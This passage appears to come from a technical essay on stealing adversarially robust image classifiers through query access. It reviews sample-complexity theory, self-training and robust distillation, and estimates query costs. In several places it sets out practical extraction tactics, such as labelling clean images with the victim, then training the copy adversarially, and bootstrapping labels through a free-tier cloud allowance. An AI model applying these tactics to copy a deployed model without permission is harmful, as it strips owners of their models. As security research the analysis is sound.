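Much of the later work on robust distillation has taken another direction. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025), for example, trains a family of smaller networks from one robust teacher, but its loss includes perturbed images, so we can't tell from its results what clean images alone would have achieved. A fairly simple direct test would be to distil one robust victim into randomly initialised and pre-trained copies, using 5,000 and then 50,000 images, with and without images from the victim's training set.

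## Why robust learning needs more examples

The failed thefts used 5,000 distinct images, while the distillation runs that produced robust students used 45,000 or 50,000. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that for one simple kind of data, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. Li and colleagues and *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* both cite this result as a motive for theft. If the result also applies to the thief's own training, it could help explain why a copy made from few images is accurate but fragile.

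### The two-Gaussian model

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input with $d$ coordinates:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The inputs form two overlapping clouds, one centred on $\theta$ and one on $-\theta$, and the learner doesn't know $\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is about $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate is about 1, while the noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. In 10,000 dimensions, $d^{1/4}$ is 10, so the noise in a single coordinate can be several times larger than the signal. Accurate classification is still possible because a classifier can combine the evidence from all the coordinates.

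A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, which moves every example to the same side, and takes the average:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

It then labels a new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough to bring this classifier's standard error down to 1%, with high probability. Bringing its robust error down to 1%, when an attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, takes

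$$n\ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples. This holds for $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, and for smaller perturbations one example is again enough.

They also proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm, including non-linear ones with unlimited computing power. It assumes that the coordinates of $\theta$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution and that $\sigma$ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$. If

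$$n\le c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 has an error of one half, so with this few examples no learner does noticeably better than that.

The two bounds differ by a factor of $\log d$, apart from constants, so for a fixed $\epsilon$ the number of examples grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixel values, so in this model robust learning would take about twice as many examples, while standard learning would still take one.

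### How averaging removes noise the attacker could use

For any linear classifier on this data, the robust error has an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use in their proofs:

$$\text{robust error}=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The term $w\cdot\theta$ is the average score in favour of the correct class, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is the most an attacker can subtract from it, and $\sigma\|w\|_2$ measures how much the score varies randomly from one test input to the next. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the standard error.

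The following example uses this formula but does not come from either paper. Let $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, and draw the coordinates of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, each weight is the true coordinate of $\theta$ plus noise of size $6/\sqrt n$. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is 0.798, so typical values are

$$w\cdot\theta\approx10{,}000,\qquad \|w\|_2\approx100\sqrt{1+\tfrac{36}{n}},\qquad \|w\|_1\approx7{,}979\sqrt{1+\tfrac{36}{n}}.$$

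With one example, the square root is 6.08 and the random variation is 6 × 608, or about 3,650. The standard error is $\bar\Phi(10{,}000/3{,}650)=\bar\Phi(2.74)$, or about 0.3%. The attacker can subtract 0.25 × 48,533, or about 12,133, lowering the average score from 10,000 to −2,133. The robust error is then $\bar\Phi(-0.58)$, or about 72%.

With four examples, the square root falls to 3.16. The attacker can subtract only 6,308, the random variation is 1,897, and the robust error is $\bar\Phi(1.95)$, or about 2.6%. The last column of the table gives the lowest average robust error any learner could achieve, which requires a different calculation.

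| Examples | Most the attacker can subtract | Standard error | Robust error, averaged classifier | Robust error, best possible learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,133 | 0.3% | 72% | 29% |
| 2 | 8,695 | Below 0.01% | 31% | 9% |
| 4 | 6,308 | Below 0.01% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 5,278 | Below 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The improvement comes from removing noise in the weights. After one example, the noise in a typical weight is six times as large as the signal. This does little harm on ordinary test inputs, because the resulting errors have random signs and mostly cancel over 10,000 coordinates. But the attacker chooses the sign of each change according to the sign of the weight, so every noisy weight adds to the damage. If the weights were exactly $\theta$, the attacker could subtract only 1,995, so most of the 12,133 comes from noise in the single training example.

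Averaging $n$ examples divides that noise by $\sqrt n$. While noise dominates the weights, the attacker can subtract roughly $0.8\,\epsilon\,\sigma d/\sqrt n$ from an average score of $d$. The score stays positive only if $n$ exceeds about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, this threshold scales as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, as in the theorem.

### Why no other algorithm avoids the problem

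Schmidt and colleagues proved the lower bound by considering what a learner can know about $\theta$ after $n$ examples. Its best guess is the average, shrunk towards zero:

$$\mu=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,w$$

Given everything the learner has seen, new inputs from the two classes are spread around $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If every coordinate of $\mu$ is smaller than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\mu$ from each input of class +1 and add it to each input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose, because the same two perturbations work against all of them.

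A typical coordinate of $\mu$ has size $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, but the largest of $d$ such coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as large. The factor of $\log d$ arises because the proof requires the attacker to cancel even the largest coordinate. In the worked example, that coordinate is about 0.65 after one example, too large for an attacker limited to 0.25 to cancel, so this bound is practically zero. If the noise stays at $0.6\,d^{1/4}$, the bound for one example rises to about 7% at a million coordinates and 48% at two million.

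However, an attacker can do a lot of damage without cancelling every coordinate. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives a formula for the lowest error any learner can reach in this model, which removes the gap of $\log d$. After one example, about 87% of the coordinates of $\mu$ are smaller than 0.25. The attacker can erase these and reduce each of the others by 0.25, which leaves $\mu$ with a length of about 3.4, compared with noise of 6.1. The lowest possible robust error is therefore $\bar\Phi(3.4/6.1)$, or about 29%, even though the standard error can be as low as 0.3%.

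The learner that achieves this minimum drops every coordinate of $\mu$ smaller than $\epsilon$ and reduces the rest by $\epsilon$ before using them as weights. The averaged classifier keeps the small coordinates, which the attacker can reverse. Dan and colleagues point out that the averaged classifier's robust error generally stays above the best achievable level even with unlimited data.

The theorems don't give a usable estimate of how many images a real dataset needs. The formal upper bound has a constant of 64 and requires noise of at most $d^{1/4}/32$, which is 0.31 in 10,000 dimensions. At that noise level, the constant in the lower bound is 1/8,192. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 500,000, in addition to a factor of $\log d$. "Nearly tight" describes only how they grow with the dimension.

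### Binary data, where thresholding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. The two classes have exactly opposite typical patterns, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. When $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for a standard error of 1%.

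Linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand perturbations comparable in size to $\tau$. For perturbations larger than $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

The learner can solve this completely by thresholding each input before classifying it, replacing every value of zero or more with +1 and every negative value with −1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.9 can move a 1 to 0.1, but the thresholding step turns it back into a 1. The classifier therefore receives the original input, and one example is enough for a robust error of 1% at any $\epsilon$ below 1.

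The researchers then tried thresholding on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. Pixels in photographs take values over the whole range, so rounding them doesn't recover the original image.

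### Experiments on photographs

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified the whole training set correctly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under PGD. The network was therefore flexible enough to be robust on its training images, but that robustness did not generalize well to new ones. On MNIST, test accuracy under attack was about 90%, close to the training accuracy under attack.

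They also trained networks on random subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size, they recorded the best accuracy across several training perturbations and, in some cases, more than one network size. They always needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

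These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that the number of images is the whole cause. Adversarial training can also overfit if it runs too long, so that accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Part of the gap at a given number of images may therefore come from the training method.

### How the gap depends on the data

Later work found that the number of extra examples robust learning needs varies enormously with the distribution. Dan and colleagues compare two pairs of Gaussian clouds with unit noise and class means of length 6. In the first pair, the mean is spread evenly over all coordinates, and in the second it lies in a single coordinate. Without an attacker, both pairs are equally easy to classify.

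In 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of the spread-out mean is 0.06. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.06 erases the difference between the classes, and no amount of data helps. The same attacker can only reduce the concentrated mean from 6 to 5.94, which hardly matters. For attacks limited by Euclidean length, Dan and colleagues found that robustness can slow learning by a factor that ranges from constant to exponential in the dimension.

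The clouds in these models overlap, whereas real image classes are often well separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies data that some linear classifier can label correctly throughout every perturbation ball. Even then, for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least of order $d/n$, while the standard error of a max-margin classifier is only of order $1/n$. An accurate boundary can lie anywhere between the classes, but a robust one may have to fit into a narrow gap, which the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes to find.

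The dependence on dimension disappears if the classes are further apart than the attack requires. When a linear classifier could withstand perturbations of radius $r+\gamma$, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error at radius $r$ is of order

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the input space. A wider margin can therefore do the same work as more examples.

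*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, also finds that robust models need more examples than accurate ones. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions and easier when classes are farther apart. According to the survey, most of the formal results concern simple artificial distributions, so the sizes of these effects on real images remain uncertain.

### A theorem with no extra cost

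In seeming contradiction to all this, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness requires no extra examples in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Their result is for two-class problems and a known family of classifiers. Let $D$ be the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If some member of the family is correct throughout every ball, a learner can reach a robust error of at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

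$$O\!\left(\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}\right)$$

clean labelled examples. Ordinary learning has the same bound. Montasser proved this case independently and slightly earlier in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026).

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains many classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and takes a majority vote at every point. Each classifier has to be correct throughout the balls around its own training examples, which is an idealized form of adversarial training. If one example is left out and the vote fails somewhere in its ball, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example must be wrong at that point, while every classifier trained with it is right. You could therefore tell from the classifiers' errors which examples each one had left out. A family with VC dimension $D$ has too few patterns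 of errors for the vote to fail in this way on more than $60D$ examples, however large the sample.

This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result, because a worst-case bound has to cover the hardest distribution. Linear classifiers through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 10,000, so on the hardest data even ordinary learning needs on the order of 10,000 examples. The two-Gaussian data is far easier. An accurate classifier needs only one example, and a robust one needs on the order of $\sqrt d$, which is far more than one but still well below the worst case.

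### Whether the lower bound applies to a thief

In these theorems, $n$ is the number of independent draws from the data. It corresponds to a thief's seed images rather than to the query budget, because flipping or cropping a photograph doesn't produce a new independent example. The million queries that Li and colleagues allowed therefore count as only 5,000 examples.

The theorem by Schmidt and colleagues also assumes that each example comes with its true label. A thief gets the victim's answers instead, and the victim may have learned from far more data than the thief has. The victim's answers can therefore contain information about $\theta$ that true labels don't, so the lower bound does not formally apply to theft.

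With hard labels from a very accurate victim, the bound still nearly applies. The following argument is a simple extension and not part of the published theorem. Suppose the victim's label differs from the true one with probability $\eta$. The chance that at least one of $n$ labels differs is at most $n\eta$. If none of them differs, the thief has exactly the same training set as an honest trainer and ends up with the same classifier. The thief's expected robust error is therefore at least

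$$\text{the honest trainer's lower bound}-n\eta.$$

In the worked example, an averaged classifier trained on six examples has a standard error of about one in several billion and a robust error of 0.15%. If the owner deploys it, a thief who gets one hard label from it can't achieve a robust error below about 29%. With six queries, the thief can match the classifier by averaging, but an honest trainer could do the same with six labelled examples.

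This argument does not apply to the victim that Li and colleagues attacked, because it requires the expected number of wrong labels, $n\eta$, to be well below 1, and for that victim it was about 850. Distillation experiments by Seguin and colleagues suggest that those errors may even help the thief. A victim's labels can therefore be worse than true labels for accuracy but better for robustness, a possibility that Schmidt and colleagues had no reason to consider.

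A thief who sees scores is further from the theorem's assumptions. If a linear victim returns exact scores, the thief can recover all its weights after enough independent queries. In principle, a single answer could hold any amount of information if the owner returned enough digits, so no lower bound on the number of queries can hold for every kind of score. Real services return far less information, and experiments are needed to measure how much their scores help.

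Prior knowledge can also help. The lower bound averages over all possible values of $\theta$, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm could do well on real images while failing on most other problems. The thresholding step in the Bernoulli model is one example of useful prior knowledge, and a thief's pre-trained network could be another, although ordinary pre-training may favour fragile features. The examples also don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that, in the two-Gaussian model, a learner with enough unlabelled examples needs only one labelled example.

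Where the lower bound applies, it sets a minimum number of clean queries needed for robustness. The matching upper bound shows that, in this model, enough clean examples make the averaged classifier robust without adversarial training. This result depends on the data. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, an attacker could reverse every weak feature, so ordinary training on true labels stayed fragile however many examples it had. In the two-Gaussian example, about 80% of the coordinates of $\theta$ are larger than the attacker's limit of 0.25, so most of what the classifier learns survives the attack.

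The theorem by Hanneke and Shaeiri goes further, because it holds for any distribution and requires only clean inputs with labels. Suppose a two-class victim belongs to a known family and never changes its answer within a perturbation ball. If the thief uses the victim's answers as labels, the victim is the member of the family that is correct throughout every ball. The theorem then guarantees that enough clean queries can produce a copy with constant-in-the-ball robustness, provided the thief trains it correctly. This guarantee has little practical use for deep networks, because the number of examples in the bound grows with VC dimension, which is usually at least comparable to a network's number of weights. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, the bound would require at least tens of millions of distinct images.

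## Clean queries combined with adversarial training of the copy

The broad version of the claim is false because a thief can use the victim to label clean images and then train the copy adversarially on them. How well this works depends mostly on how many images the thief has.

### One clean query per image

The thief sends images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to the victim $c$, stores the answers, and trains the copy $h_\theta$ by solving

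$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,c(x_i)\big).$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the victim's answers in place of the true labels, and *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* calls it the straightforward way to steal robustness. The victim appears in the formula only as $c(x_i)$, its answer to the unperturbed image $x_i$. Finding the worst perturbation $\delta_i$ requires gradients of the copy, which the thief can compute because they own the copy.

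The perturbations change as the copy trains, but the stored labels stay the same, so the thief needs no more queries after the first pass. An attack with 5,000 images therefore takes 5,000 queries, compared with up to a million in the boundary-query attack of Li and colleagues.

The goal is constant-in-the-ball robustness, so the copy doesn't have to reproduce what the victim does at nearby points.

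A short inequality shows how much the victim's mistakes can cost. If the copy is wrong at some perturbed point, then either it has moved away from the victim's clean label or that label was wrong to begin with. Averaging over images gives

$$\text{robust error of } h\;\le\;R^{C}(h,c)+\text{clean error of } c.$$

The thief can attack the copy on a few labelled images kept out of training to estimate $R^C$, the share of images on which some perturbation makes the copy's prediction differ from the victim's clean label. The victim's clean error is fixed, at about 17% for the main victim in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

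The victim's robust error doesn't appear in this bound, so an equally accurate victim with no robustness would give the thief the same guarantee. With hard labels, it is therefore somewhat misleading to say that the attack steals robustness, because the thief takes the labels and produces the robustness by local training.

### Why robustness needs many images but few labels

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* uses a similar inequality to split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

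$$\text{robust error of } f\;\le\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf 1\{f(x')\neq f(x)\}\Big]+\text{clean error of } f.$$

The first part, instability, is how often a perturbation changes the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. It can be measured and reduced without labels, which are needed only for the clean error.

For most networks, instability is a larger problem than clean errors. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had about 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. Of its 54 points of robust error, 13 come from clean errors and 41 from answers that change under attack.

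This suggests a way around the lower bound on examples that Schmidt and colleagues proved: use a small labelled set to train an accurate classifier, let it label a large unlabelled set, and train the robust model on the result. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analysed this method, known as self-training, in the two-Gaussian model. Let $n_0$ be the number of labelled examples that gives a classifier with an error of at most one third. They proved that those labels, together with

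$$\tilde n\ge 288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled examples, bring the expected robust error down to 0.1% when $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough. With true labels throughout, the corresponding bound has a 4 in place of the 288. The number of examples grows with the dimension in the same way in both cases, though a factor of 72 is not small.

Labels this unreliable are good enough because wrong labels cancel part of the signal in the averaged classifier but leave most of its direction intact, while the noise keeps shrinking as examples are added. If a victim gives the wrong label at random on 17% of inputs, the signal is multiplied by $0.83-0.17=0.66$. The thief then needs about $1/0.66^2$, or 2.3, times as many images to get the same ratio of signal to noise.

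Unlabelled images unrelated to the task do more damage. Carmon and colleagues also modelled a set in which only a share $\alpha$ of the inputs carried any signal. The learner then needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs, and so $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total. If half the images are irrelevant, it needs four times as many altogether.

### Experiments with labels from another classifier

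Self-training experiments closely resemble this theft, with the first classifier in place of the victim model. Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to label 500,000 more from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They then trained a wide ResNet on all 550,000 images, once with ordinary training and once with TRADES.

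Ordinary training gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD, while TRADES gave 89.7% and 62.5%. The labels for the extra images came from the same kind of non-robust classifier in both cases, so the training method accounts for the difference. The published TRADES model, trained without the extra images, had 84.9% clean accuracy and 55.4% under attack.

Predicted and true labels were compared directly on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos with a core set of 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000. With pixel changes of at most 4/255, adversarial training on the core set alone reached 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with predicted labels and 86.4% with true labels, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

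Uesato and colleagues used far fewer labels, keeping 4,000 from CIFAR-10 and treating another 32,000 training images as unlabelled. Their method reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 32.5% for the best method that used only the 4,000 labelled images and 55.5% for a model given all the true labels.

They also varied the quality of the labels, using classifiers with error rates from 7% to 48% to produce them. Label quality matters for a thief because robust victims make more mistakes than ordinary ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%, a range that includes the 17% of Li and colleagues' victim. Even with 48% of the labels wrong, the extra images still raised it by about six points. Clean accuracy was much more sensitive. In ordinary training, each additional point of label error lowered it by roughly 0.8 points. The victim's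 mistakes should therefore hurt the copy's clean accuracy more than its robustness.

The source of the images made a larger difference. When Uesato and colleagues took the 32,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. In an experiment with the full labelled training set, adding 200,000 web images gave 62.18% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack, but adding 500,000 gave only 58.04%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. Uesato and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger set containing more images that didn't belong to any of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues benefited from 500,000 images, perhaps because they chose them with a classifier that had an eleventh class for everything else.

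A thief has to do this filtering too. An ordinary ten-class victim has no "none of these" class, so it will label a picture of a teapot as a ship or a truck. If the victim returns scores, the thief can discard images that it classifies with low confidence, much as Uesato and colleagues did with their own network.

Some of the measured gains depend on the attack. With 200,000 web images and a network of the same size, Uesato and colleagues beat TRADES by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 points under a stronger one (53.35% against 52.58%). A deeper network raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 56.30%. They had found that their networks were underfitting the enlarged training set, so a thief may also need a larger copy to benefit from many images.

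These experiments differ from theft in an important way because the final models always also trained on some images with true labels, which a thief doesn't have. The results on wrong labels suggest that lacking true labels isn't a serious handicap, but they don't test this directly.

### Matching a robust victim's scores inside the ball

So far the victim's robustness has played no part. It can help if the victim returns scores. Goldblum and colleagues combined distillation with adversarial training in a method they call adversarially robust distillation, with the loss

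$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t_\theta(x+\delta_\theta),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t_\theta(x),\,y\big)\Big],$$

$$\delta_\theta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(S^t_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The student $S$ receives the perturbed image $x+\delta_\theta$, while the teacher $T$ receives only the clean image $x$, so the student learns to match the teacher's scores for $x$ everywhere in the ball around $x$. The weight $\alpha$ balances this matching term against the usual loss $\ell$ on true labels. Most of the experiments set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the true-label term. The factor $t^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at a high temperature $t$.

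The table compares MobileNetV2 networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with different targets. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD.

| What the network learned to output | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels (ordinary adversarial training) | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Scores of an ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
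| Scores of a TRADES-trained WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

The MobileNetV2 student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was more robust than its teacher, which had 44.46% robust accuracy. The student's architecture may explain part of this, since MobileNetV2 reached 46.90% without a teacher. But it can't be the whole reason, because a ResNet-18 student that Goldblum and colleagues trained with the same teacher reached 51.21%.

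The ordinary ResNet-18 had no robust accuracy, yet its student reached 44.61%. Using the robust ResNet-18 as the teacher instead added only 5.6 points, so most of that student's robustness came from local training on perturbed images rather than from the teacher. Plain distillation from the robust ResNet-18, with no perturbed images, had given 38.21% robust accuracy, so the two sources of robustness overlap considerably.

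Robust distillation also worked on CIFAR-100, where plain distillation had failed. A MobileNetV2 student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its WideResNet teacher's 28.36%, compared with 1.30% under plain distillation. This run gave the true labels 7% of the weight in the loss, and a thief without those labels could only use the victim's top class in their place.

The search for $\delta_\theta$ in these experiments also used the true label $y$. A thief would again have to use the victim's top class instead, or look for the perturbation that moves the student's scores furthest from the teacher's. Goldblum and colleagues tried the second option, and it lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

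When Goldblum and colleagues compared the student with the teacher's scores on the perturbed image instead of the clean one, both clean and robust accuracy fell. In this setting, a thief who paid for perturbed queries would have ended up with a worse copy. One likely reason is that the teacher's scores are less reliable on perturbed images. They also note that one can store the teacher's scores before training starts, so a single clean query per image can be enough.

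The robustness held up fairly well under stronger versions of PGD. The student of the TRADES-trained WideResNet had 49.98% accuracy after 1,000 steps and 50.30% after 20 steps with 100 random restarts. Goldblum and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

The method saves no computation over adversarial training. A faster version, which reuses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the network, took about as long as plain distillation. A student of the TRADES-trained WideResNet reached 37.07% robust accuracy with this version and 21.69% with plain distillation.

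### When the thief has only 5,000 images

Li and colleagues tested a version of the attack with their usual 5,000 seed images, first making an ordinary copy with clean queries and then training it adversarially. At its most robust, the copy had 63.54% clean accuracy and 30.38% accuracy under 20-step PGD. By the end of training, clean accuracy had risen to 68.58%, but robust accuracy had fallen to 23.41%.

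This decline is called robust overfitting. The network keeps getting more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Clean accuracy can keep improving meanwhile, so a thief who tracks only that won't notice the problem. In related runs, Li and colleagues added a training technique meant to reduce overfitting, but robust accuracy still fell.

The thief can detect the decline by holding back some labelled images and attacking the copy on them at intervals, and can then keep the most robust version. This needs no extra queries, but it leaves fewer images for training. Li and colleagues apparently chose their most robust copy using the same images they used for the reported results, so 30.38% may be slightly too high.

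Even so, the figure is slightly higher than the 29.88% that their boundary-query copy reached at its most robust. The boundary-query copy had higher clean accuracy, 71.24% against 63.54%, and, unlike the clean-query copy, did not lose robustness later in training. On CIFAR-100, the clean-query copy reached 34.86% clean accuracy and 13.80% robust accuracy, the latter about half its victim's. The boundary-query copy did better on both measures.

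Training with true labels on the same number of images gives similar results. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* reports results for adversarial training on subsets of CIFAR-10, and those results appear here beside the other figures.

| Images | Source of the labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | True labels | 60.57% | 30.54% (7-step PGD) |
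| 5,000 | Robust victim | 63.54% | 30.38% (20-step PGD) |
| 10,000 | True labels | 73.79% | 37.48% (7-step PGD) |
| 50,000 | True labels | 85.40% | 49.99% (7-step PGD) |
| 550,000 | True labels for 50,000, ordinary classifier for the rest | 89.7% | 62.5% (tuned PGD) |

The networks and attacks differ, and the thief's copy was pre-trained, so small differences mean little. Still, the thief with 5,000 images did about as well as an honest trainer with the same number. The poor result seems to come from the shortage of images, and there is little sign that the victim's labels made it worse.

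The same paper shows that unlabelled images can help a learner with few labels. With 10,000 labelled images, adding the other 40,000 without their labels raised robust accuracy from 37.48% to 42.48%. But the perturbations had to be strong. When the researchers used one small PGD step instead of seven, robust accuracy fell to 2.27%, although clean accuracy rose to 78.64%.

Scores may help a thief with few images keep more clean accuracy than hard labels do. Li and colleagues adapted adversarially robust distillation to their setting. At their most robust, the copies trained with hard labels had 57.82% clean accuracy and 27.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, and those trained with scores had 67.36% and 26.98%. But their paper is inconsistent about whether the queries were clean. One passage describes the victim's answers as predictions for clean images, and another lists the queries as perturbed,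 so these results may not belong to the clean-query case.

The copy performs much worse when the query images don't suit the victim's task. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 victim using 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, which shows different kinds of objects. The attacker queried the victim for labels and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on the labelled images. The copy had 34.22% accuracy on clean images and 22.58% under PGD.

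About 66% of the images this copy classified correctly stayed correct under attack, compared with 48% for the copy made from CIFAR-10 images at its most robust. This copy had learned to keep its answers stable, but too few of them were right. This fits the distinction between instability and clean error, although the answers of a network that has learned little may also be hard to change.

The 34.22% figure may understate what a thief could do with such images. The paper reports 43.98% clean accuracy for a boundary-query copy trained on half of the CIFAR-100 test images, but Li and colleagues had earlier reported 59.82% for a very similar attack. The paper's set-up seems to have lowered all its results, possibly because it lacked a pre-trained starting network.

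### What more images and computation can buy

The 75.28% record for CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison comes from a list of 98 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The newest of these models date from 2024. The record had also moved slowly before that, from 70.69% in 2023 to 71.07% with a modified architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 74% in 2024.

To plan that model, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the results with a formula for the loss:

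$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. The loss $E$ remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Bartoldson and colleagues let $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so less realistic images both slow the improvement and raise $E$.

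Image quality also changes how best to divide computation between network size and number of images. With the worst generator tested, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of computation and the best number of images as the 0.27 power. With a much better generator, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43. Given 100 times as much computation, the best number of images therefore grows about 3.5 times with the worst generator and about 7 times with the better one, and the rest of the computation goes to a larger network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also stresses that low-quality images limit the gains from scaling.

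This is a problem for a thief with few images. The generators in the study produced close imitations of CIFAR-10 images. Someone with only 5,000 images of a kind that isn't publicly available would have to train a generator on those or adapt an existing one, and the generated images would probably be worse.

Computation is less of an obstacle. Training the 74% model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that $10^{30}$ operations would occupy 25,000 high-end graphics cards for about 3,000 years. At that speed, a single card would perform $10^{21}$ operations in about four weeks. Real training runs more slowly, but a well-funded thief could afford it. A much smaller run, with 200 passes of adversarial training over 5,000 images on a ResNet-18, would take less than an hour at the speed Li and colleagues measured.

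Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that going far beyond the present record, to match people, would take $10^{30}$ operations. They estimate that people get about 90% of the attacked images right, and the fitted formula levels off at around the same point. In a small test with human volunteers, roughly 10% of the images that AutoAttack produced no longer looked like their original class, so no classifier could be expected to assign them that class. The gap between 75% and the achievable accuracy is therefore nearer 15 points than 25.

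It would be impractical for most thieves to have the victim label all 300 million generated images used to train the 74% model. Li and colleagues cite a free allowance of 5,000 images a month on Amazon's service, at which rate the labelling would take one account 60,000 months. A thief can instead send the victim a few thousand images, train an ordinary copy on the answers, and use that copy to label the rest, as in self-training. Carmon and colleagues found that 8,000 labelled images and their 500,000 unlabelled ones were enough to beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images, although they had used CIFAR-10 labels to select the unlabelled set. At Amazon's free rate, 8,000 queries would take one account two months.

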